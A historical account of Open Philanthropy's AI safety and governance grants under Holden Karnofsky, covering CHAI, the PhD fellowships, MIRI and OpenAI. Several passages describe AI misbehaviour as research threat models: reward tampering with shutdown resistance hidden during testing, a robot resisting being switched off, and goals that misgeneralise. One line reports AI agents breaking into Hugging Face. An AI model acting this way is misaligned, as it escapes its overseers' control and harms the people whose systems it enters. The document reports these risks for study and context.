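# Open Philanthropy's AI Safety and Governance Grants under Holden Karnofsky, 2016–2023

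## How the AI program began, who ran it and how it grew

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is an American grantmaking organization that advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on their giving. Its staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, pays for most of them. By late 2025 the grants totaled more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

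Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and then Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs. From 2016 until 2023 he oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on the risks of advanced AI. The money went to university centers, PhD students, independent institutes, the research lab OpenAI and a policy center in Washington.

### A research call in 2015

Open Philanthropy made its first sizable AI grant a year before it made AI a priority. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an all-volunteer nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of that. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, an outside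 AI researcher who advised the staff on technical grants. They found more good proposals than $6 million would cover. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the organization added $1,186,000, and the institute's grant competition funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants.

Musk's gift had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy's money removed that obstacle, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their projects over a longer period.

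The staff also recorded problems. The institute had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong bids from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the winning bids were on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. This was a serious gap because deep learning became the basis of the leading AI systems.

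The grant was an early case of field-building, which means funding people, centers and careers to create a research field rather than to produce particular results. Open Philanthropy warned at the time that it did not expect to be able to judge with confidence how well the projects were succeeding. Most of the grants that followed are hard to evaluate for the same reason.

### Karnofsky's case for AI in 2016

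In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. His argument relied on a new term, "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could meet this definition without having the full range of human abilities. A system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on some world-changing technology, or by performing, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Surveillance or weapons technology built on AI would also count if it changed the world enough.

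Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

Expert surveys supported Karnofsky's 10% estimate. In the one he considered most useful, the median answer for when there would be a 10% chance of machines being able to do most human professions was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky thought the answers were off the cuff, and that people who answer such surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The advisors and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do.

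The main question was whether AI would need many specialized inventions or only a few general ones. Recent results favored the second view but did not settle the question. On a standard image-recognition test, for example, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human, and deep learning accounted for much of the progress. The advisors' list of open problems was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky also addressed the objection that AI researchers had raised false hopes before. He replied that he could find one clear period of over-optimism, ending in the 1970s, and that forecasts since then had been fairly cautious.

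He acknowledged that this was thin support for a large commitment. The three advisors were junior researchers and, in his words, "close friends". Most of the conversations were not documented, and he did not expect the essay to persuade outsiders.

After the forecast, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* assessed AI against the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to any cause.

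**Importance.** Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. An authoritarian government, for instance, might gain an overwhelmingly powerful technology and misuse it. An accident could happen if a capable system pursued the goal its programmers had written down rather than the one they meant. He gave the example of a system that learns by collecting a numerical reward. If it became capable enough, it could tamper with its own reward sensor and resist attempts to switch it off, and it might show no sign of this in testing. He did not think a catastrophic accident especially likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough that it mattered anyway. He ranked job losses lower because they would probably come gradually and leave time to respond.

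**Neglectedness.** AI research had plenty of money, but little of it went to reducing the risks from AI. The few organizations working on those risks had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk, the only other large private donor Karnofsky knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

**Tractability** had long been his main doubt. If transformative AI were far off, it might use methods so different that work done in 2016 would be useless. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year estimate, since the methods of 2016 were more likely to matter if the technology came soon. Researchers had also shown him technical problems they could start on at once. Even if that work produced no useful results, more people would understand the subject because of it.

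Behind all three tests lay hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's policy of accepting that most grants may achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Under that policy a 10% chance is no reason to hold back, provided the stakes are large enough. The commitment in 2016 was mainly one of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, as few good grants were ready to make. Karnofsky planned to look for four main kinds:

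- grants to existing groups that already worked on AI risk;
- support for the most important technical problems, through academic centers, research calls, workshops or individual researchers;
- independent analysis of strategy and policy;
- "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and its risks.

Open Philanthropy tested the plan by seeking conversations with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and spoke with 25 of them. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected and came away slightly more confident. This is weak evidence because most of the 25 had not thought much about the question, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. The conversations were also confidential, so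 outsiders cannot check the summary.

Karnofsky listed his own reservations: catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, the big AI labs might do all the necessary work without help, and publicity might lead to premature regulation. He also worried about an "echo chamber", in which his advisors and the effective altruism community (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) reinforced each other's views.

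He had reason for that last worry. Open Philanthropy had disclosed several ties related to the 2015 research call. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific advisor. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. These disclosures let readers see how small the circle was.

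### The staff and advisors

A small group ran the program. Daniel Dewey had helped administer the 2015 research call while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was working with Open Philanthropy by May 2016 and a year later was the program officer in charge of AI risk. Nick Beckstead, a friend and former coworker of Dewey, was a GiveWell research analyst in 2015 and took part in decisions on the call. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been MIRI's executive director, was also a GiveWell analyst. He wrote the reviews of AI forecasting that Karnofsky drew on in 2016, and later led the grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society.

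Open Philanthropy relied on Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano for technical judgment. Christiano was a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers want. Some of the advisors had ties to OpenAI, which complicated the later grant to that lab.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) proposed tracking the growth of the field, which he could at least measure, because nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants help. He acknowledged that growth might turn out to be the wrong goal. The plan for technical work was fairly clear, because university departments already had people with the right skills. Dewey spent a good deal of time with professors before funding them, since the problems that interested Open Philanthropy were unusual and hard to explain. On governance, he admitted that the organization did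 not know how to build a field, and he called its efforts "scattered and experimental".

Dewey had left by May 2021, and in August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave him $175,000 for his own alignment projects. Beckstead had left by early 2022 to run a new fund for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018 and, by her own account, began making grants in November 2022, when she was the only person focused mainly on funding technical research. It is unclear who, if anyone, did that job full time between Dewey and Cotra. Cotra went on to lead technical safety grantmaking in 2024, according to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

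Peter Favaloro, who joined her in technical grantmaking, later wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back and that they had been hard to hire. But he added that when the staff looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding.

Another team, formed around the beginning of 2019 under the name "worldview investigations", tried to write down the reasoning behind the program. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing computers with biological brains and evolution. Tom Davidson studied how fast AI might then improve and whether it could cause explosive economic growth, and Joe Carlsmith examined the risk that AI systems would seek power. Their reports were meant to let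 a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisors follow the argument and point out errors, which Karnofsky's 2016 essays had not done. Because the reports came after the first large grants, they could inform only later decisions.

### How the organization decided on a grant

Usually one staff member, the grant investigator, examined a possible grant and argued for or against it. For some of the largest recipients in the effective altruism community, Open Philanthropy instead set up a small committee of staff and outside advisors, who read the recipients' materials, discussed them and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Members could also vote to save part of the money for later. Each grant was the average of the votes, so one enthusiastic member could increase it, which suited hits-based giving. If two members wanted to give a group $2 million and a third wanted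 $5 million, the group would get $3 million, rather than the $2 million it would get under a majority vote.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff found it hard to judge the right size for these grants and felt they were overseeing the recipients less than they should. Staff also suspected that other donors overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had looked into these groups, which matters for anyone who treats its grants as an endorsement.

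The committee was at work by February 2019, when it was the grant investigator for Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a two-year grant of $2,652,500 that the institute (MIRI) could spend as it saw fit. The committee's votes also set the size of MIRI's next grant, $7,703,750, although Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams.

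### Growth from 2015 to 2023

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from 2022, took the 107 grants listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in the organization's database, converted them to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year. The table shows the line's value for each year, not the amount Open Philanthropy actually gave. These values were calculated back from the analysis's forecast for 2025, after removing the inflation it assumed. For 2022, the table instead shows the total of the grants in the database with that year's date and the same label.

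The label excludes grants for effective altruism groups and careers, even when AI was part of their purpose. The last column lists some individual grants alongside the trend, including those to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Year | AI grants, $ millions | Some grants of that year, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 (trend) | Future of Life Institute, 1.2 |
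| 2016 | 12 (trend) | CHAI, 5.6 |
| 2017 | 22 (trend) | OpenAI, 30 |
| 2018 | 31 (trend) | – |
| 2019 | 40 (trend) | CSET, 55; MIRI, 2.7 |
| 2020 | 50 (trend) | MIRI, 7.7 |
| 2021 | 59 (trend) | – |
| 2022 | 72 (sum of grants) | Deep learning alignment projects, 14.5; MIT, 13.3; Redwood Research, 10.7 |
| 2023 | – | Center for AI Safety, 4.0 and 1.9 |

A few big grants dominate these numbers. The OpenAI and CSET grants were each larger than the trend line's figure for the whole year in which they were made. Together they equal about two-fifths of the roughly $216 million that the trend implies for 2015 to 2021. In 2022 the three largest entries made up just over half of the year's total. The linear trend explains only 42% of the variation between years, and with seven data points its upward slope is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The program clearly grew, but a jump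 from one year to the next may only reflect the start of a large multi-year grant.

Growth stalled briefly at the end of 2022. FTX collapsed that November, along with the fund that Beckstead ran, so more projects sought money from Open Philanthropy. The same month, Karnofsky put a soft pause on most new commitments in the longtermist portfolio, the grants that Open Philanthropy justified mainly by their effect on the long-run future. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) ended the pause on 30 January and gave new guidance on how good a grant had to be.

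### Karnofsky's changes of role

Karnofsky announced on 15 June 2021 that Alexander Berger would become co-chief executive with him (Karnofsky 2021, *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*). Berger took global health, farm animal welfare and other causes with more measurable results. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the worldview investigations, and both men reported directly to the board.

Karnofsky announced his leave on 23 February 2023 in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*. The leave began on 8 March. He planned to spend about three months, possibly more, on safety standards for AI labs, and Berger ran the organization alone in the meantime. A reader asked in the comments on the announcement whether giving to longtermist causes would now shrink, and Moskovitz replied that he expected it to rise. His reasons were that FTX's fund was gone, he had come to expect advanced AI sooner,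 and Open Philanthropy had not spent its full budget the year before.

On 27 July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive, and Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy instead of returning to his old job (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). Early in 2024 Lempel, who had left and come back, became interim head of the work on global catastrophic risks, including AI (Berger, *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*). Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, on 29 April 2024 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*).

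Grants dated after 8 March 2023 therefore belong to a different period, even if staff had begun work on some of them earlier. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists one of these, an April grant of $4,025,729 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In October, after Berger had taken over permanently, the same group received an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

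### One large funder

Open Philanthropy's share of the field's funding depends on what counts as AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017, but Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI alone came to $10 million a year for three years.

Critics have objected more to what such a large funder leaves out than to the amount it gives. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from December 2024, listed among the gaps several categories of work that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding, think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence, and groups that fell below its bar for funding, such as most of those working on the mathematical theory of agents. The post added that Open Philanthropy could be wrong about some of these groups, and that it had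 probably underfunded technical safety because it struggled to hire.

Open Philanthropy conceded much of this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It had also been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was "playing catch-up". It called for more donors and claimed that it could usually point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar from Good Ventures. That figure comes from an organization looking for partners, but it is also an admission that good projects were going without money.

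The same appeal put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the figure for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. The organization committed $168 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. If the two figures cover the same kinds of work, its share was roughly between a fifth and two-fifths of the total.

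The sums have since grown far larger than any in Karnofsky's time. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The $108 million alone is one and a half times the total of all the AI grants of 2022.

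## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, academic groups and fellowships

Three months after Karnofsky made AI a priority, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. Seven other professors joined him, three at Berkeley and two each at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

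### Why a center, and why Russell

Open Philanthropy's staff thought a center would give researchers who were curious about AI safety somewhere to learn about it, and that some of them might then make it their career. They also thought it would let researchers already in the field spend more time on it. They hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would help establish AI safety as a subject within machine learning. The staff had been studying how philanthropists built earlier fields, and their impression was that new academic centers were very common in the successful cases. They did not say how common centers were in the failed ones.

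Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. He also communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field.

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so it could cover more than half of the first year's budget but only about a sixth of the later one. His other funding was modest:

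- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute;
- about $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency;
- about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation.

Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but such grants are hard to win, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. It knew of no other donor likely to give a substantial sum soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce a center without such a gift. CHAI would therefore probably not have opened in 2016 without this grant.

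### Learning what people value

CHAI's research addressed the kind of accident Karnofsky had described, in which a machine pursues the wrong goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers specify a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone act, assumes the person is trying to achieve something, and looks for the reward that best explains the behavior. It can then plan its own actions to maximize that reward. A system that watched people drive might infer that they want to arrive on time but will accept a delay to avoid hitting a pedestrian, even though nobody had specified either preference.

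The center planned to apply this method to sources such as text and video. It also planned to study goals that contain vague terms such as "health" and "death", how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and human inconsistency, which makes people's goals hard to infer. For example, a system that watches a weak chess player and assumes the player is competent could conclude that the player wants to lose.

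In 2016 the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisors proposed a cooperative version, in which the person knows that the machine is learning and can teach it. Teaching is likely to be much faster than having the machine learn only by watching, according to CHAI's *Our People*. A year later they used the same idea to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off.

Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2 points. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner does so only when the action would do harm, the expected value rises to 6. The robot gains by deferring because it is unsure what the owner wants, while the owner knows. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, acknowledged that this solves only part of the problem. A robot that wrongly came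 to believe it knew the owner's preferences perfectly could still resist being switched off.

### The forecast

When it made the launch grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the relevant technical advisors would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had started recording such forecasts in early 2016 so it could check them later, according to its *Internal Forecasts*.

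Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the result of its CHAI forecast. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives only totals for the whole organization. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. In the group that includes 50% forecasts, 69 of 151 (46%) came true, so forecasts at this level were about right on average. Even if the CHAI forecast was scored as true, that would be modest evidence, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and one advisor's approval was enough to pass the reputation test.

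### Later grants to CHAI

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. It renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, including a revision in April 2024. The renewal averages $2.4 million a year, more than double the first grant's yearly average.

More money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and pays for services on behalf of university researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's work with CHAI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire engineers, after professors and students persuaded its staff that CHAI could make more progress with more of them. A further $705,000 paid for another year of engineers and two years of general help to CHAI. Some time after February 2022,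 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for interns. These grants, including the first, come to about $19.6 million.

### What CHAI and its graduates did

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five. Its annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) put the number of invitations at about 250. Just over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly, but these were self-reports from people the organizers had chosen largely on the recommendation of earlier participants.

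Russell took the center's ideas to a wider audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. He also added them to the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use. The textbook may be CHAI's widest influence on computer scientists, though nobody has measured it.

Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. A little later, CHAI researchers and their collaborators trained a program to look for weaknesses in Go-playing systems that were stronger than any human, and it found a way to beat them. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called the winning strategy "silly" and said no human would fall for it. The experiment showed that a system can perform far above human level on average and still fail badly against an opponent that looks for its flaws.

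Many of CHAI's former students now work on AI safety. Rohin Shah went to Google DeepMind's safety team and Sam Toyer to OpenAI's. Lawrence Chan joined METR, which tests what AI models can do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy later funded. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT after giving a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI. Russell knew of no earlier hire like this at a major university.

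CHAI was only partly responsible for these careers. Hadfield-Menell began his PhD in 2013 and Shah in 2014, before the center existed. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, became interested through a course that Russell taught in the spring of 2016, a few months before the grant. The center's contribution is clearer in Shah's case. He was studying programming languages, became convinced that AI safety mattered, and moved in 2017 to CHAI, where he had advisors and colleagues in the new subject.

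### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

CHAI depended on one professor and his colleagues, but in 2018 Open Philanthropy began to fund doctoral students wherever they were studying, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. It chose the first fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy's staff planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

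In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) advertised up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal. Fellows received $40,000 a year to live on, plus tuition and fees. Students who already had funding could apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
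| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1,840,000 |

The 2021 figures are uncertain because Good Ventures reported five fellows and $1.3 million, while Open Philanthropy reported four fellows and $1 million but profiled five people. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. Altogether, the program supported about 40 students for about $8.7 million, or a little over $200,000 each.

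The early classes covered a broad range of research. The 2018 fellows included Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat top professionals, and Jon Gauthier, who modeled how people learn language. Others worked on making systems reliable or explaining what neural networks do. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Such work makes AI more powerful, however concerned the researcher is about its risks. By 2022 the emphasis had shifted toward alignment. In the profiles Open Philanthropy published that year, at least six of the 11 fellows described aligning AI with human wishes or values as part of their research.

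Several fellows had ties to CHAI. Hendrycks (2020) and Adam Gleave (2022) were CHAI students, and Gleave later founded FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. Smitha Milli (2019), also from CHAI, joined Meta, where she studies how ranking algorithms affect people. Ruth Fong (2018) moved to Princeton and later won another Open Philanthropy grant.

The 2022 class seems to have been the last, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained why. Dewey, who had investigated the grants for every class up to 2021, had left by then. The organization was also trying a more directed way to fund academics.

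### The 2021 call for alignment proposals

In late 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, and recipients had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Explaining the call, Beckstead and Bergal warned that if developers trained large neural networks on rewards from human evaluators, the evaluators might be unable to judge the work properly. A network might also learn a goal that looks right in training but is wrong in new situations.

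The call named four research directions. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, one of them outside the four:

- **Measuring and forecasting risks** (two recipients), for example by studying how systems exploit flaws in their rewards.
- **Enhancing human feedback** (seven), so that people can supervise tasks that are hard or expensive to judge.
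- **Interpretability** (six), which means working out how a neural network produces its answers.
- **Truthful and honest AI** (eight), meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

The grants total $16,604,737 after a revision in May 2025, up from the 2022 figure of $14.5 million given earlier. The revised total is about $690,000 per named recipient. All but one of the recipients worked at universities or similar institutes. They included Fong, Hadfield-Menell and Michael Wellman, one of CHAI's founding investigators, so the earlier grants had helped produce some of the people the call could fund.

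Open Philanthropy again sent smaller sums for academics through BERI, including $140,050 for work with David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who also won funding in the call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy held another, larger call and planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas.

### Did the academic money help?

One objection to these grants is that academics may do much the same work as before and describe it as safety research. They need to publish, finish degrees and win tenure, and none of this requires them to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The broad early fellowships are open to this criticism, and the 2021 call is too, to some extent. Only two of its recipients worked on measuring the risks, while 15 worked on human feedback or truthfulness, topics that many language-model researchers would have found interesting anyway.

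CHAI's main theoretical results concern machines designed from the start to be uncertain about what people want. Companies have instead trained large language models, which, as Russell pointed out in 2023, work according to unknown principles. It is unclear how much CHAI's proofs can help with these models, but its experiments on the models' weaknesses apply more directly.

The field-building reply is that the early papers matter less than the people who wrote them. CHAI sent most of its papers to the leading mainstream conferences because Russell wanted its approach to become normal in AI rather than remain within a small safety community. On this view, even a paper of little direct use can help train a student or make the subject respectable enough for a university to hire in it. The careers of Shah, Hendrycks, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell support this reply. But Open Philanthropy selected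 people who were already talented and interested, and no comparison group shows what they would have done without the money.

There is better evidence that these grants trained people than that they produced methods for making advanced AI safer. The fellowship cost about $200,000 a person, and under hits-based giving, a few fellows who became founders or leading researchers could justify the whole cost. That argument is harder to make for CHAI, which cost more than twice as much, unless its workshops and textbook changed the views of many people who never studied there.

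### New nonprofits and training programs

From 2021, Open Philanthropy also funded groups dedicated to working on AI safety or training people for it. These groups can choose projects based on their relevance to AI risk, without having to fit them around teaching or a thesis.

Some of the money paid for training programs much shorter than a PhD. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $400,000 in June 2022 for summer fellowships run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Good Ventures was supporting it through BERI by 2024, according to tax filings in Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. MATS has since hired Daniel Filan, another former CHAI student, as a research manager.

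FAR AI grew more directly out of the academic work. Its founder, Gleave, helped develop the attack on the Go programs, and Vael Gates, who also studied at CHAI, runs FAR AI's community work.

The largest of these grants went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $10.7 million in 2022. Its early projects included interpretability and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to make it fail. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that by 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That year, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate.

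## Two organizations outside academia: MIRI and OpenAI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after a long technical review. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Both grants were general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI largely on its research and had doubts about that research. It funded OpenAI mainly because a seat on the board might let it influence a leading AI lab.

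### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. In its main program, "agent foundations", researchers tried to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI thought that without such a theory, people building a very capable AI system would not understand its reasoning well enough to make it safe.

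Few people were clearly qualified to judge this work, which often fell between academic subfields. Open Philanthropy therefore organized its own review:

1. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored newer staff, to show what another hire might add. This also avoided older work on which Christiano, one of the technical advisors, might have collaborated.
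2. Two of the four advisors (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.
3. The fifth result, called "logical induction", was still confidential. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.
4. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and whether it would make advanced AI safer. Beckstead, the main grant investigator, looked into management, staffing and budget.
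5. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss what they had found.

Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Someone who has not computed the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. The other result was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

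The reviewers thought most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the paper on self-reasoning programs, and its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have produced it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison may be too harsh on MIRI, since a supervisor can help most in a field with established methods.

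The advisors also generally did not think that solving the research problems MIRI was working on was crucial to reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the possibility that had made AI seem urgent to Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the program's potential tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest of the four advisors, tended to be the most optimistic.

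### Why MIRI still got a grant

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI despite its doubts. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, so the reviewers might be missing something. MIRI would also add researchers to a small field without drawing many away from the top AI labs. It was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people to focus on how those approaches could fail. In May 2016 MIRI had also announced a second research program, closer to ordinary machine learning, which might go better.

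Some of the money was a reward for past work. Since at least 2001, MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values, and the advisors and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review.

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against it, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It also thought that MIRI's staff had little experience with machine learning and that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk.

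Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, partly to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

### MIRI's predictions and objections

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, to predict them. Soares published his forecasts for the outside reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The last column of the table gives the reactions that Open Philanthropy and MIRI later reported.

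| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL (self-reasoning programs) | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning | 8% | 57% | 35% | Not an important result |

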